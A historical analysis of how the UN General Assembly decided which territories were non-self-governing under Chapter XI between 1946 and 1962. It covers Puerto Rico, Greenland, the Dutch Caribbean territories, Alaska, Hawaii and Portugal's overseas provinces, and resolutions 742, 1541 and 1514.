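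Guatemala defended geography as a factor for a different reason. Its delegate told the Fourth Committee that a territory's location affected the security of the surrounding region, and recalled that the American states had agreed during the war to take over any European colony that an enemy threatened. This explains why American governments were especially interested in nearby European colonies, but not why a people separated from the governing state by a mountain range should have a weaker claim than one separated from it by a strait.

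The majority had rejected Belgium's reading but had not agreed on its own definition, so the pattern of 1946 remained the working rule. Belgium's campaign also gave independent states a reason to write that rule down, because requiring geographical separation would keep most of their own peoples outside Chapter XI. The Assembly included such a criterion in its formal principles in 1960.

### Indigenous peoples after the Belgian thesis

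Indigenous peoples in independent states got separate rules in 1957, when the ILO adopted Convention 107, a treaty on their protection and integration. It bound only the states that ratified it and offered no route to independence. Belgium told its parliament in November 1958 that the convention did not cover the native population of the Congo, according to the Chambre des Représentants' *Mededeling aan het Parlement* (1958). The two groups, which Belgium had once insisted were in the same position, now came under different texts.

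Later scholars, including Pearson, have taken the exclusion more seriously than the delegates of 1952 did. The legal scholar James Anaya, later the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples, made a broader criticism in *Indigenous Peoples in International Law*. He argued that decolonization treated the whole population of a colony as the unit of self-determination and bypassed the political communities that existed before colonization. If he is right, extending the list to more countries would not have been enough, because indigenous peoples inside listed colonies also had to accept borders and majorities that the colonial powers had created.

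In 2007 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The votes against came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which all later endorsed it. Belgium had named peoples in all four countries in 1952. Article 3 states that indigenous peoples have the right to self-determination, which Belgium had never asked for in its thesis. Article 4 provides for autonomy in their internal and local affairs, and Article 46 rules out any reading that would authorise breaking up a state.

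The Declaration did not amend Chapter XI or the criteria for the list. It does not define an indigenous people, require states to report under Article 73(e), or give the Assembly a procedure for deciding a people's status. Since then, the Assembly has added only one territory to the list, French Polynesia, which is an overseas possession.

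## The General Assembly claims the power to judge removals, 1949 to 1959

Other members argued about when Chapter XI stopped applying to a territory, while Belgium argued about which peoples it covered. France, Britain and the United States had already stopped reporting on twelve territories without a vote. The underlying issue, which delegates called the question of competence, was whether the administering power or the General Assembly decides that a territory has become self-governing.

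### Two answers to the question of competence

On 2 December 1949, in resolution 334 (IV), the Assembly first claimed responsibility for giving an opinion on the principles by which members chose the territories they reported on. It also asked the committee that examined colonial reports to study the factors that show whether a people fully governs itself, according to a 1953 report to the UN General Assembly.

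The colonial powers held to the view, which France had taken in 1949, that only the governing state could decide. Australia's delegate, Percy Spender, repeated it at the UN General Assembly's *459th Plenary Meeting* (1953). The Dutch argued more specifically from the exception in Article 73(e) for "constitutional considerations". They said that once an elected local parliament ran the economy, schools and social services, the government in The Hague no longer had the responsibility or the knowledge to report on them. On this view, the reports could stop well before a territory was politically self-governing.

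Guatemala's delegate, Mendoza, rejected both arguments in the Fourth Committee in 1952, according to United Nations records. He said Article 73 was like a clause in a contract, and one party could not decide alone what it required. He also warned that the number of listed territories was falling fast enough to make Chapter XI obsolete. He said this was mostly because governments had handed over control of schools and economic affairs while keeping political power.

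In 1950, the jurist Hans Kelsen had supplied a legal basis for the Assembly's role. He argued that Article 10 of the Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it (as summarised in Hillebrink 2007, *Political decolonization and self-determination*). Kelsen thought that treating colonies as a purely domestic matter would make Chapter XI illusory.

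Mendoza's contract analogy is a good reason not to let a colonial power judge its own case, but it does not show that the Assembly had the right to judge instead. Parties to a contract usually take such a dispute to a court, and UN members never took this one to the International Court of Justice. Kelsen's argument supports only a power to make recommendations, so the Assembly could decide how the UN would treat a territory but could not make a government report on it.

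### Three groups of factors and no weights

The Assembly adopted a first list of factors in January 1952. The UN General Assembly's *Factors which should be taken into account* (1952) points out that the Charter required a "full measure" of self-government, and that the French and Spanish texts were just as emphatic. A provisional list followed in December 1952, and a special committee revised it over eight meetings in July 1953. The Assembly adopted the final version on 27 November 1953 as resolution 742 (VIII), by 32 votes to 19, with 6 abstentions.

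The UN General Assembly's *Factors which should be taken into account* has three groups of factors, one for each way of becoming self-governing:

- **Independence.** The territory is responsible for its own acts in international law, can join the UN, conducts its own foreign relations and defence, and chooses its own form of government without outside control.
- **Other separate systems of self-government.** The people have freely chosen a status short of independence, can change it later, and run their internal affairs. The group also covers geography, culture, foreign relations and eligibility for the UN.
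- **Free association on an equal basis, as an integral part of another country or in some other form.** The people have agreed to join, and they have the same citizenship, representation in the national legislature, access to public office and local rights as everyone else in the country.

The Assembly added that independence was the main route to self-government, and that association with another state counted only if it was free and on a basis of absolute equality. It did not say how many factors a territory had to satisfy or which mattered most. Each case was to depend on its own circumstances.

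Mexico had sponsored the main amendments to the text, but its delegate, Espinosa y Prieto, called the factors "simple lists of considerations providing a framework for debate", after which each delegate could vote as he saw fit. He said that none of the factors showed how much self-government was enough.

There was a case for leaving the factors loose. In the 1952 debate the Dutch delegate, Riemens, had imagined a small archipelago, which he named the Alan Burns Islands after his British colleague. Its people had an elected government, were delighted to receive full control of their internal affairs, and did not want independence. He said they would be surprised to learn that eligibility for UN membership was one of the factors, since they could not afford to send anyone to New York. If such a people could choose only between independence and trusteeship, their right to decide meant little.

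Mendoza replied that a people choosing between two evils will take the lesser one. To learn what they really want, someone has to offer them independence as well. This is a fair condition, and it would not have prevented Alan Burns's islanders from choosing to stay with Britain. The Assembly included it in resolution 742 as "freedom of choice", but only as one factor among many. Delegates could therefore claim to be applying the resolution whether they approved a new status because the people had voted for it or rejected it because the ballot had left out other options.

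Not all the administering powers were hostile to the exercise. In its *Memorandum by the United States Government* (1953), the United States told the Secretary-General that a list of factors could be useful to states that governed such territories. It had a practical interest in the subject because it had just announced that it would stop reporting on Puerto Rico.

### Puerto Rico's new constitution

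The United States took Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898. In 1950 Congress passed a law, "in the nature of a compact", that let Puerto Ricans write a constitution for their internal government. Voters accepted the law in 1951 and approved the constitution in March 1952. Congress struck out a section on social rights, such as the right to work, before approving the constitution, which took effect on 25 July 1952.

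It created a commonwealth, called in Spanish an *Estado Libre Asociado* ("free associated state"). Puerto Ricans elected their own governor and legislature and had their own courts. The United States kept control of defence, foreign relations, currency and tariffs, and federal laws continued to apply on the island. Puerto Ricans were American citizens, but those living on the island could not vote for president, and their one representative in Congress had no vote.

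On 19 January 1953, President Truman's last full day in office, Austin (1953), the American representative at the UN, told the Secretary-General that further reports on Puerto Rico were no longer "necessary or appropriate". Austin's successor, Lodge (1953), sent the island's constitution in March, with a letter from Governor Luis Muñoz Marín asking for the reports to end. Lodge quoted the island's constitutional convention, which had declared that "the last vestiges of colonialism" had disappeared.

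The American delegation to the Fourth Committee included Antonio Fernós Isern, Puerto Rico's representative in Congress. On 30 October the committee heard that Puerto Rico "was not subject to any superior authority" and that its government's power came from the sovereignty of its own people, according to UN General Assembly records. But the committees that recommended the 1950 law had reported to Congress that it would not change Puerto Rico's fundamental political, social and economic relationship with the United States.

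### The objections

Puerto Rico's Independence Party, which had come second in the 1952 election with about a fifth of the vote, opposed the American case. Its supporters and other groups asked the Fourth Committee for a hearing, but the committee refused. In Puerto Rico, a 1948 law had made it risky to campaign for independence, and the authorities had imprisoned the leaders of the small Nationalist Party after its armed revolt in 1950. *The Rise and Fall of Puerto Rican Independence* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, also describes FBI efforts to persecute and covertly disrupt the movement.

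India's delegate, Mrs. Menon, did not deny that a people could choose association with the United States, but she said they had to be free of external pressure when they made the agreement and the vote had to take place in complete democratic freedom. India was not satisfied on either point and proposed that a six-member committee hear the petitioners and report back in a year. The Fourth Committee rejected this by 34 votes to 18, with 7 abstentions. Yugoslavia warned that approving the American decision would set "a dangerous precedent" for other colonial powers.

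Costa Rica's delegate, Cañas, argued that Puerto Ricans had voted for their status in ballots whose honesty nobody disputed, and asked whether the Assembly would now tell them they had chosen wrongly. Mendoza replied that the Assembly had to judge whether the status amounted to a full measure of self-government, not whether it was good or popular. In his view it did not, because Puerto Rico still depended too much on the United States.

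### The factors applied to Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico was neither independent nor an equal part of the United States, so the factors for "other separate systems of self-government" fit it best.

| Factor | Case that Puerto Rico was self-governing | Case that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the people | More than 80 per cent of voters approved the constitution | Nationalist leaders were in prison, and the UN heard no independence supporters |
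| Freedom of choice, including independence | Voters could have rejected the new arrangement | Neither ballot offered independence or statehood, and rejection meant keeping the old colonial law |
| Freedom to change the status | President Eisenhower promised to recommend independence if the island's legislature asked for it | Congress would still have had to agree |
| Geography | Distance had not prevented close ties | Sea separates the island from the mainland |
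| Ethnic and cultural differences | The association respected the island's culture | Puerto Ricans were a distinct, Spanish-speaking people |
| Political advancement | Puerto Ricans had universal suffrage and a working party system | Critics did not dispute this |
| Foreign relations | Puerto Ricans had agreed that Washington should conduct them | Puerto Rico could not make treaties and had no vote in the Congress that dealt with them |
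| Claims by other states | No other state claimed the island | None |
| Eligibility for the UN | Eisenhower would welcome an independent Puerto Rico as a member | The Commonwealth itself could not join |
| Internal government | The island elected its governor and legislature and had its own courts | Federal laws applied, and Congress had altered the constitution |
| Participation in government | Elections for local office were regular and free | Islanders had no vote in choosing the federal government |
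| Economic, social and cultural control | The island ran its own schools and budget | Washington set tariffs, and India called the economy dependent on the United States |

The American case was strong on local democracy but weak on freedom of choice and the freedom to change course, the factors that distinguish a people's own decision from a reform offered by its ruler. The lack of a vote in Congress also makes it hard to call the association equal. The critics had the better case by the resolution's criteria, though a delegate who gave most weight to the referendum could disagree in good faith.

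Liberia's delegate, Lawrence, voted for the American position even though he did not believe that anyone would maintain that Puerto Rico had attained a full measure of self-government. He explained that the committee had refused to hear the petitioners, which left him with only the statement of the United States to consider.

Later events have supported the critics. In 2016 the US Supreme Court held in a double jeopardy case that Puerto Rico's power to prosecute crimes ultimately comes from Congress. That year Congress also created a board with authority over the island's budget.

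### How the Assembly voted on Puerto Rico

On 5 November 1953 the Fourth Committee approved the American decision by 22 votes to 18, with 19 abstentions, as Wadsworth (1953), Lodge's deputy, reported to Washington. But the critics secured an amendment stating that the Assembly was competent to decide whether a territory was self-governing, so the United States abstained on a resolution in its own favour. The next day Bolton (1953) complained in *Press Release No. 1808* that members had taken advantage of a particular case "to inject the competence issue".

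American diplomats looked for support in the weeks around the vote. In an urgent telegram, Lodge (1953) passed on a recommendation that the embassy in Honduras approach the foreign minister or the president, because the Honduran delegate had made "apparently uninformed and unfriendly statements" and seemed to lack instructions. Honduras voted against the resolution in committee but for it in the full Assembly three weeks later. In February 1954, Allen, a State Department adviser, wrote in *General Observations and Comments on the First Part of the Eight Session* that the United States had won approval "only through the most strenuous efforts" in New York and in various capitals.

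The full Assembly took up the matter on 27 November and first spent most of the afternoon arguing about what majority it needed. Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority of those voting on "important questions". It lists the trusteeship system among these but does not mention Chapter XI. Espinosa y Prieto, for Mexico, concluded that a simple majority was enough for any question about listed territories. Gladwyn Jebb, for Britain, saw no logic in treating trust territories as important and colonies as unimportant. The Assembly sided with Mexico by 30 votes to 26. Several delegates then protested that they had thought the motion covered only the list of factors, but the Assembly voted 34 to 21, with 4 abstentions, against limiting it to the list.

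The United States lost the dispute over the voting rule. Frances Bolton, who handled the case, had insisted that the resolution on Puerto Rico "definitely requires a two-thirds majority". Before the Assembly voted, Lodge delivered Eisenhower's promise on independence. The Assembly then adopted resolution 748 (VIII) by 26 votes to 16, with 18 abstentions. Under the rule the United States had defended, the resolution would have needed 28 of the 42 votes cast, and the United States would have lost. Resolution 742 would also have failed by two votes.

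In *Cessation of the transmission of information under Article 73 e*, the UN General Assembly recognised that Puerto Ricans had "effectively exercised their right to self-determination" and considered that Chapter XI no longer applied to them. It also expressed confidence that the wishes of both the Puerto Rican and American peoples would be given due regard if either party wanted to change the association. The resolution again included the clause on the Assembly's competence, which members had approved separately by 34 votes to 19, with 7 abstentions. Only thirteen states voted for both that clause and the resolution as a whole.

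Sixteen of the 26 votes in favour came from Latin America, whose twenty republics made up a third of the membership. The opponents had little in common. Five belonged to the Soviet group. Others, including India, Indonesia, Burma, Mexico and Guatemala, doubted that the island was self-governing or that the Assembly had examined the question properly. Australia and Belgium agreed that the United States was right to stop reporting, but voted against because they denied that the Assembly had any say in the matter.

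Bolton said afterwards that the Assembly "cannot and does not decide" a territory's status, whatever the wording of its resolution. According to Mbengue, her government has nevertheless relied on resolution 748 ever since to argue that Puerto Rico's status is no longer a matter for the UN. But the Special Committee has held hearings about Puerto Rico since the 1970s.

### The Netherlands Antilles and Suriname

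The Assembly treated the Netherlands differently that same afternoon. The Dutch had stopped reporting on Suriname and the Netherlands Antilles, whose freely elected parliaments had full power over economic, social and educational affairs under an interim constitution. Representatives of both territories supported the decision to stop. The Assembly still asked the Netherlands to keep reporting until the Assembly itself decided otherwise, and approved the paragraph containing this request by 35 votes to 13. The Dutch delegate, Spits, answered that his government could not act against its constitution or the wishes of the two parliaments.

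The factors explain part of the difference. The Dutch arrangement was provisional, and neither territory had held a referendum on it. But the Netherlands also had no group of sixteen states to call on.

In December 1954 a new Charter for the Kingdom of the Netherlands made Suriname and the Antilles autonomous partners of the European Netherlands. The Kingdom, in which the Dutch government had the most power, kept control of defence and foreign affairs. Delegations from the three countries had negotiated the Charter at round-table conferences, and the elected parliaments of Suriname and the Antilles approved it, again without a referendum.

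When the Dutch returned to the Assembly in 1955, they feared that Belgium would anger the anti-colonial states by repeating its thesis. Hillebrink found that they asked Britain to persuade the Belgians not to make a radical speech. On 15 December the Assembly adopted resolution 945 (X) by 21 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. It agreed that reports were no longer required, but "without prejudice" to resolution 742, and it did not state that either territory had attained a full measure of self-government.

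### Greenland

Denmark met less opposition over Greenland in 1954. Its new constitution of June 1953 had turned Greenland from a colony into part of the kingdom, with two seats in the Danish parliament. The elected Greenland council had approved the change unanimously in September 1952. Danish voters approved the constitution in a referendum, but the government did not hold the vote in Greenland. On 22 November 1954 the Assembly accepted, in resolution 849 (IX), that Denmark would stop reporting on Greenland. The vote was 45 to 1, with 11 abstentions.

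The Danish Institute for International Studies published a history of the process in 2007, *Afvikling af Grønlands kolonistatus 1945–54* ("Phasing out Greenland's colonial status"). The institute found that Danish officials had given the council no alternative to integration and very little time to consider the proposal. The thinly populated north and east of the island had no members on the council. Denmark also had its own motive for integration, which would free it from reporting to the UN.

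These findings show that Greenland's integration did not meet the test of free choice that Mendoza had proposed, and that the Assembly did not pursue the matter. They do not show that Greenlanders opposed integration, since many of their leaders wanted equality with Danes and an end to colonial rule, and the council might have made the same choice with more time and other options. Danish law has since moved closer to Mendoza's view. Greenland gained home rule in 1979, and the Self-Government Act of 2009 recognises that its people have a right to self-determination under international law.

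### Alaska and Hawaii

In 1959 Alaska and Hawaii became American states. Residents had voted for statehood by about five to one in Alaska and more than nine to one in Hawaii. They gained full representation in Congress and votes for president, making this the clearest case of integration on equal terms that the Assembly had yet considered. The Assembly accepted the end of reporting on both territories in resolution 1469 (XIV) of 12 December 1959, with much less argument than over Puerto Rico.

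Later critics have questioned who voted and what choices they had. Neither ballot offered independence. By then settlers and their descendants outnumbered the indigenous peoples in both territories, and everyone's votes were counted together. Hillebrink cites several writers who have used the UN's later criteria to argue that Hawaii should return to the list, and one who has questioned Alaska's removal. In 1993 Congress apologised for the American part in overthrowing the Hawaiian kingdom a century earlier, and acknowledged that Native Hawaiians had never given up their claim to sovereignty in a plebiscite or referendum. The critics' argument depends on treating Native Hawaiians as the people entitled to decide, because the result is hard to dispute if that right belonged to all the islands' residents.

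### What decided the cases

Popular opinion does not seem to have carried the most weight in the Assembly's decisions. Puerto Rico had held two popular votes and Greenland none, yet Greenland's removal won almost every vote cast in the Assembly and Puerto Rico's fewer than two-thirds. Equality explains some of the difference, since Greenland, Alaska and Hawaii received voting seats in a national legislature and Puerto Rico did not. The factors therefore had some influence, mostly in helping delegates accept integration on equal terms. The Assembly approved the removal of all six territories, although none had held a vote that offered independence.

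Alliances mattered most when some factors favored removal and others did not, as in Puerto Rico's case. Canada voted against the United States, and Britain and France abstained, so the vote did not divide simply between the West and its critics. The United States had its advantage in Latin America, where it had influence with many governments, several of which admired Muñoz Marín.

The Assembly's membership also determined whose doubts about removals counted. In 1953 only four members were in Africa, including South Africa. By the end of 1959 the Assembly had grown from 60 members to 82 and included more former colonies.

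By then the Assembly had established in its resolutions that it could judge whether a territory governed itself, but it had not yet made any government resume reporting. The administering power still chose the new status, the timing and the question put to the inhabitants, and the Assembly voted on the result. On the day it accepted the removal of Alaska and Hawaii, the Assembly set up a committee of three states that administered territories and three that did not, to write clearer principles on when a government had to report.

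## The General Assembly lists territories against their rulers' will, 1955 to 1962

Portugal joined the United Nations on 14 December 1955, the same day as Spain and fourteen other states. It governed Angola, Mozambique and seven smaller possessions in Africa and Asia, none of which was on the list. In February 1956 the Secretary-General asked the new members whether they administered any territories covered by Article 73. Portugal answered eight months later, in a single sentence, that it had none. According to *O litígio entre Portugal e a ONU (1960-1974)* (Duarte Silva, 1995), a history of the dispute that followed, Portugal's ruler, António de Oliveira Salazar, had studied the question with his foreign minister.

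Portugal argued that it was one country spread over several continents. UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 618th Meeting* (1957) records its argument that the constitution made Portugal a unitary republic whose sovereignty was "one and indivisible". On this view, Angola was an overseas province, not a colony. Critics pointed out that Portuguese law had called these places colonies until 1951. Franco Nogueira, who spoke for Portugal, replied that it had first called them provinces in about 1576.

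After judging whether governments could stop reporting on Puerto Rico and Suriname, the Assembly had to decide whether it could make a government start reporting on a territory.

### The votes of 1957

Five states (Ceylon, Greece, Liberia, Nepal and Syria) proposed a committee to study how Chapter XI applied to the new members and what they had said in their replies. The Fourth Committee approved the idea in February 1957 by 35 votes to 33, with 4 abstentions. The full Assembly then split 35 to 35, with 5 abstentions, and the proposal failed.

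Ireland, itself a former possession of a European power, voted for Portugal. Frederick Boland, Ireland's ambassador to the UN, explained the vote to Dublin in *Confidential report from Frederick H. Boland to Seán Murphy* (1957). He thought the Portuguese position "to say the least of it, naive". But he also thought that the Asian and African campaign against colonialism had become irrational, and that its leaders ignored their own principles when their interests were at stake. His examples were India's attitude to Kashmir and Indonesia's claim to West New Guinea. He had a point about the inconsistency, but it didn't show that Angola governed itself.

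The proposal's supporters tried again that November, with a text that did not mention Portugal. Hansard (1958) gives the votes as 42 to 27 in the Fourth Committee, with 8 abstentions, and 41 to 30 in the full Assembly, with 10 abstentions. This time they had a clear majority, but they fell seven votes short of the two-thirds the Assembly required. Britain voted against both times, and a minister told Parliament it did so because Portugal regarded the provinces as part of its metropolitan territory.

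In 1953 the Assembly had decided that a simple majority was enough for questions about listed territories, and the United States had won its case on Puerto Rico under that rule. By 1957 the Assembly was treating such questions as "important" ones that needed two-thirds. The Charter allows members to add categories of important questions by a simple majority, so a narrow majority could impose the two-thirds requirement on everyone else. Portugal's delegation valued the two-thirds rule highly. Duarte Silva quotes one of its members, Adriano Moreira, calling it the UN's stabilising principle and a protection against "the dictatorship of the irresponsible majority".

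Yugoslavia proposed asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the dispute. The Assembly's legal committee could not agree on what to ask, and the request went no further. In 1961 France blamed the Soviet group and some Commonwealth members for this, and Yugoslavia blamed Portugal and France.

### The Committee of Six

The committee that the Assembly had set up in December 1959 consisted of three members that administered listed territories (Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and three that did not (India, Mexico and Morocco). It met in New York from 2 to 22 September 1960 under an Indian chairman, C. S. Jha, and worked from an Indian draft. The members agreed unanimously on twelve principles, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee of Six on the Transmission of Information* (1960).

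The committee balanced governments that reported against governments that did not, and Iraq's delegate called its make-up a guarantee of complete impartiality. But no territory on the list of Non-Self-Governing Territories had a seat. India, Mexico and the United States had all been on Belgium's 1952 list of countries with peoples inside their borders on whom they did not report, and no member had a reason to extend the reporting duty to such peoples. India also claimed Goa from Portugal, and Morocco claimed Ifni and part of the Sahara from Spain.

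Members also disagreed on some points despite their unanimity. Britain recorded a doubt about universal suffrage because it thought a territory might become fully self-governing before everyone there could vote. Morocco wanted the UN to supervise any vote on integration as a matter of principle, but the draft said only that supervision "may be desirable". Togo, which had joined the UN that month, and Tunisia proposed to make supervision necessary. They settled for a sentence that let the UN supervise when it thought fit, and the Fourth Committee accepted it by 38 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

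### The twelve principles

The Assembly adopted the principles on 15 December 1960 as an annex to resolution 1541 (XV). The full text is in the United Nations publication *The Trusteeship System and Non-Self-Governing Territories*.

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| I | The Charter's authors had in mind territories "then known to be of the colonial type". Governments owe reports on them while their peoples lack a full measure of self-government. |
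| II | These territories are evolving towards a full measure of self-government. The duty to report continues until they attain it, and then ceases. |
| III | The duty is an international obligation, and governments should fulfil it with due regard to international law. |
| IV | Prima facie, a government must report on a territory that is geographically separate and "distinct ethnically and/or culturally from the country administering it". |
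| V | Once a territory meets Principle IV, other elements may count, including administrative, political, juridical, economic or historical ones. They support the presumption if they arbitrarily place the territory "in a position or status of subordination". |
| VI | A territory can reach full self-government in three ways: (a) independence as a sovereign state, (b) free association with a state that is already independent, or (c) integration into such a state. |
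| VII | Free association must be the people's free and voluntary choice, through informed and democratic processes. It must respect their individuality and culture. They keep the freedom to change their status and the right to settle their internal constitution without outside interference. |
| VIII | Integration must rest on complete equality, with equal citizenship, equal rights and equal opportunities to take part in government at every level. |
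| IX | Before integration, the territory should have reached an advanced stage of self-government with free political institutions. Its people must choose integration freely and with full knowledge, in an impartial process based on universal adult suffrage. The UN may supervise when it deems this necessary. |
| X | Security and constitutional considerations may limit how much information a government sends. They cannot release it from Chapter XI. |
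| XI | The only relevant constitutional considerations are those that give the territory self-government in economic, social and educational matters through freely elected institutions. The duty to report continues even then, unless the arrangement prevents the governing state from receiving the information. |
| XII | Security can justify withholding information only in very exceptional circumstances. |

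In Resolution 1541, the Assembly also told members to apply the principles "in the light of the facts and the circumstances of each case". The principles still left much less room for judgment than the 1953 factors, which were not ranked or weighted.

Principles IV and V set a two-stage test. If a territory is both separate and distinct, its ruler is presumed to have a duty to report. Members may then ask whether the ruler holds the territory in a subordinate position. The principles do not specify what would defeat the presumption, though a ruler would have a good argument if the people of a distant territory were the equals of everyone else. Distance alone does not create the presumption, and nobody proposed to list the Azores and Madeira, which are far out in the Atlantic but which Portugal had settled with its own people.

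The Philippine delegate rightly complained that the exact nature of the geographical separation was unclear. The text does not mention the sea, and Alaska had been on the list although it was on the same continent as the rest of the United States, separated by Canada. But the delegates all knew the pattern of 1946, and Principle I confirmed that Chapter XI applied to colonies as the word was ordinarily understood in 1945.

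Under Principle VI, a territory can stop being non-self-governing in three ways. As Duarte Silva notes, a people that joins another state needs a referendum, universal suffrage and free political institutions, but a people that becomes independent needs none of these. The drafters had a practical reason for the difference, because a governing state gains from a false integration and seldom from a false independence. The difference also meant that the people of a colony could become independent under leaders they had never voted for.

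### Three peoples and one test

Most members had Angola in mind. The Navajo Nation in the south-western United States and the Uzbeks of Soviet Central Asia show what happens when an expanding state reaches a people by land.

| | Angola | Navajo Nation | Uzbeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographically separate (IV) | Yes | No, American territory surrounds it | No, if the administering country is the whole Soviet Union |
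| Ethnically or culturally distinct (IV) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of arbitrary subordination (V) | Strong | Considerable, but the test stops before this | Considerable, but the test stops before this |
| A status under Principle VI | None | None that the people chose as Principle IX requires | None that the people chose as Principle IX requires |
| Result | Portugal must report | No duty to report | No duty to report |

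**Angola.** Nogueira, speaking for Portugal, challenged the first stage in the Fourth Committee on 8 November 1960. He argued that many states consist of islands or scattered parts, that practically every country contains several races, and that a racial or cultural test contradicted the committee's own opposition to discrimination (UN General Assembly, *Fourth Committee, 1041st Meeting*, 1960). His argument has some force against each criterion taken alone, but less against the two together. Portugal was also in a weak position to object to such a test, because its 1954 statute for Angola, Mozambique and Portuguese Guinea defined "Natives" as people "of the Negro race" who had not yet acquired the education and customs needed for ordinary Portuguese law to apply to them.

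Nogueira accepted the idea behind Principle V, that arbitrary economic subordination was a mark of colonialism. This was a mistake, because the evidence on Angola counted against Portugal. Guinea's delegate cited a press report that about 5,000 Africans there, one in a thousand, had the status of citizens. The delegates of Guinea and Ceylon asked how many indigenous Angolans and Mozambicans sat in the parliament in Lisbon. Nogueira said he would choose when to reply, according to the UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 1042nd Meeting* (1960).

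A year later Mexico's delegate, Castañeda, reviewed Angola's finances. Local resources had paid for 95 per cent of its development plan for 1953 to 1958, and Angola repaid the Portuguese loan that covered the rest. African farmers had to sell their crops at prices fixed by European dealers and companies. Most of the main crop, cotton, went to Portugal because Angola had almost no textile industry. Angola easily meets the conditions of both stages.

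The Navajo Nation has its own language, territory and government. The US Army drove the Navajo from their land in 1864 and let them return under a treaty in 1868. Arizona and New Mexico barred Native Americans living on reservations from voting until 1948, and Congress can still restrict what a tribal government may do. Most of this would count as evidence under Principle V, but members cannot weigh it because they reach Principle V only "once it has been established" that the territory is separate.

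Citizenship is a serious but incomplete reason for treating the Navajo differently from Angolans. By 1960 the Navajo were American citizens who could vote for president and Congress, while Angolans had no comparable rights. But Guam's people had been American citizens since 1950, and Guam was on the list. For integration, the resolution also requires that the people choose it, and no one had ever asked the Navajo.

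**The Uzbeks.** The Soviet constitution gave Uzbekistan its own republic, seats in the Soviet parliament and a right to secede, but the Communist Party allowed no free elections and Moscow decided what the republic grew. Uzbekistan produced most of the Soviet Union's cotton and sent most of it elsewhere for spinning, much as Angola did. Kazakhstan lay between Uzbekistan and Russia, so Uzbekistan was arguably geographically separate if Russia was the administering country, but not if the Soviet Union was. The principles do not settle which of the two counts as the administering country, and no delegation proposed a draft resolution to list Uzbekistan, which would have required the Assembly to consider the question. Nogueira did tell the committee that he had doubts about the Soviet and Indian replies to the Secretary-General.

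The best defence of the geographical criterion is that it gives a quick answer and that a detached territory can leave without cutting a state in two. But a territory on the edge of a state can do the same, as Uzbekistan did in 1991. If the criterion were dropped, all three peoples would reach the second stage, where their cases would differ in degree.

### Portugal is named and Spain is not

On 7 November 1960, Spain's delegate told the Fourth Committee that his government did not know what a non-self-governing territory was and accepted no obligation to report on one. But it was prepared to send information on its overseas provinces in due course, out of a wish to cooperate. The next day, eight Asian and African states introduced a draft that named the territories of both Portugal and Spain.

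Spain then talked to the sponsors. By 11 November it had "decided to transmit" the information, and the sponsors replaced their list of Spanish territories with a paragraph that recalled the promise "with satisfaction". Soviet Ukraine tried to restore the names (Ifni, West Sahara, Fernando Po and Rio Muni) but failed. Spain did better than Portugal. It kept the Assembly from naming its territories and never had to concede the legal point.

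Spain kept its word. The information committee's 1961 report to the General Assembly includes a statement by Spain on conditions in its territories, and the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories* names Felipe Esono Nsue from Rio Muni and Agustín Ondo Nchama from Fernando Po as indigenous representatives at the 1963 session.

The Assembly voted on both texts on 15 December.

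| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1541 (XV), the principles | 69 | 2 | 21 | Portugal, South Africa |
| 1542 (XV), Portugal's territories | 68 | 6 | 17 | Belgium, Brazil, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain |

Britain, the Netherlands and the United States abstained from the vote on the principles, which they had helped to write. The Soviet Union and its allies also abstained, but a few minutes later they voted to apply the same principles to Portugal.

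Resolution 1542 named nine territories: Cape Verde, Portuguese Guinea, São Tomé and Príncipe, São João Batista de Ajudá, Angola (including Cabinda), Mozambique, Goa, Macau and Timor. Ajudá was a small fort on the coast of Dahomey, now Benin. The UN General Assembly's *Transmission of information under Article 73 e of the Charter* declares that Portugal had an obligation to report on all of them "without further delay".

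Vasco Garin, the Portuguese ambassador, said that the Assembly had taken a power it did not possess and had discriminated against his country. The charge of discrimination was partly justified. Nogueira had claimed that in five of the eight overseas provinces everyone had full political rights, including the vote. The Assembly had just promised to look at the circumstances of each case, yet it listed all nine territories in one paragraph and examined none separately. Separate examination would probably not have changed the outcome. Salazar's government did not allow free elections even in Lisbon, so none of the provinces could have met Principle IX.

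The argument about the Assembly's power continued after war broke out in Angola in February 1961. That November, Castañeda said that the Charter had created a duty without naming the territories, so the Assembly could name them and its decision was binding. France's delegate replied that no resolution could bypass the Charter. If members rewrote it to suit "fortuitous majorities", he said, no one would have any safeguards, including the peoples they wanted to protect. Iran's delegate supported the listing but admitted that the Assembly's decisions were legally only recommendations. The exchange is in the UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 1204th Meeting* (1961).

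Iran had the most accurate view, and Portugal went on refusing to report. In December 1961 the Assembly condemned Portugal by 90 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, and set up a special committee to gather the information from other sources. The Assembly later asked members to boycott Portuguese trade, and the Security Council asked them to stop selling Portugal arms for use in the territories, as United Nations University's *Portuguese Territories (1961–1973)* (2024) recounts. Portugal changed its policy only after its army overthrew the government in 1974.

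### "All peoples" and paragraph 6

On 14 December 1960, the day before it adopted the principles, the Assembly passed a broader statement against colonial rule, resolution 1514 (XV). Its title is Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples. The vote was 89 to none, with 9 abstentions: Australia, Belgium, Britain, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States.

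Paragraph 2 of the 1960 Declaration states that "all peoples have the right to self-determination". Paragraph 3 adds that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation is no excuse for delaying independence, which removed the colonial powers' usual reason for waiting. Paragraph 6 condemns any attempt at the "disruption of the national unity and the territorial integrity of a country".

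The Declaration gives all peoples the right to self-determination but also rejects disrupting a country's territory, and the two provisions are hard to reconcile if read literally. The Navajo and the Uzbeks are peoples by most definitions, but if either had left the United States or the Soviet Union, it would have disrupted that country's territory. The Declaration does not define "people" or "country". It makes better sense when read with resolution 1541, because a colony is then separate from its ruler's country and its population can leave without breaking up that country. On this reading, the right belongs to the whole population of a colony and applies only within the colony's borders.

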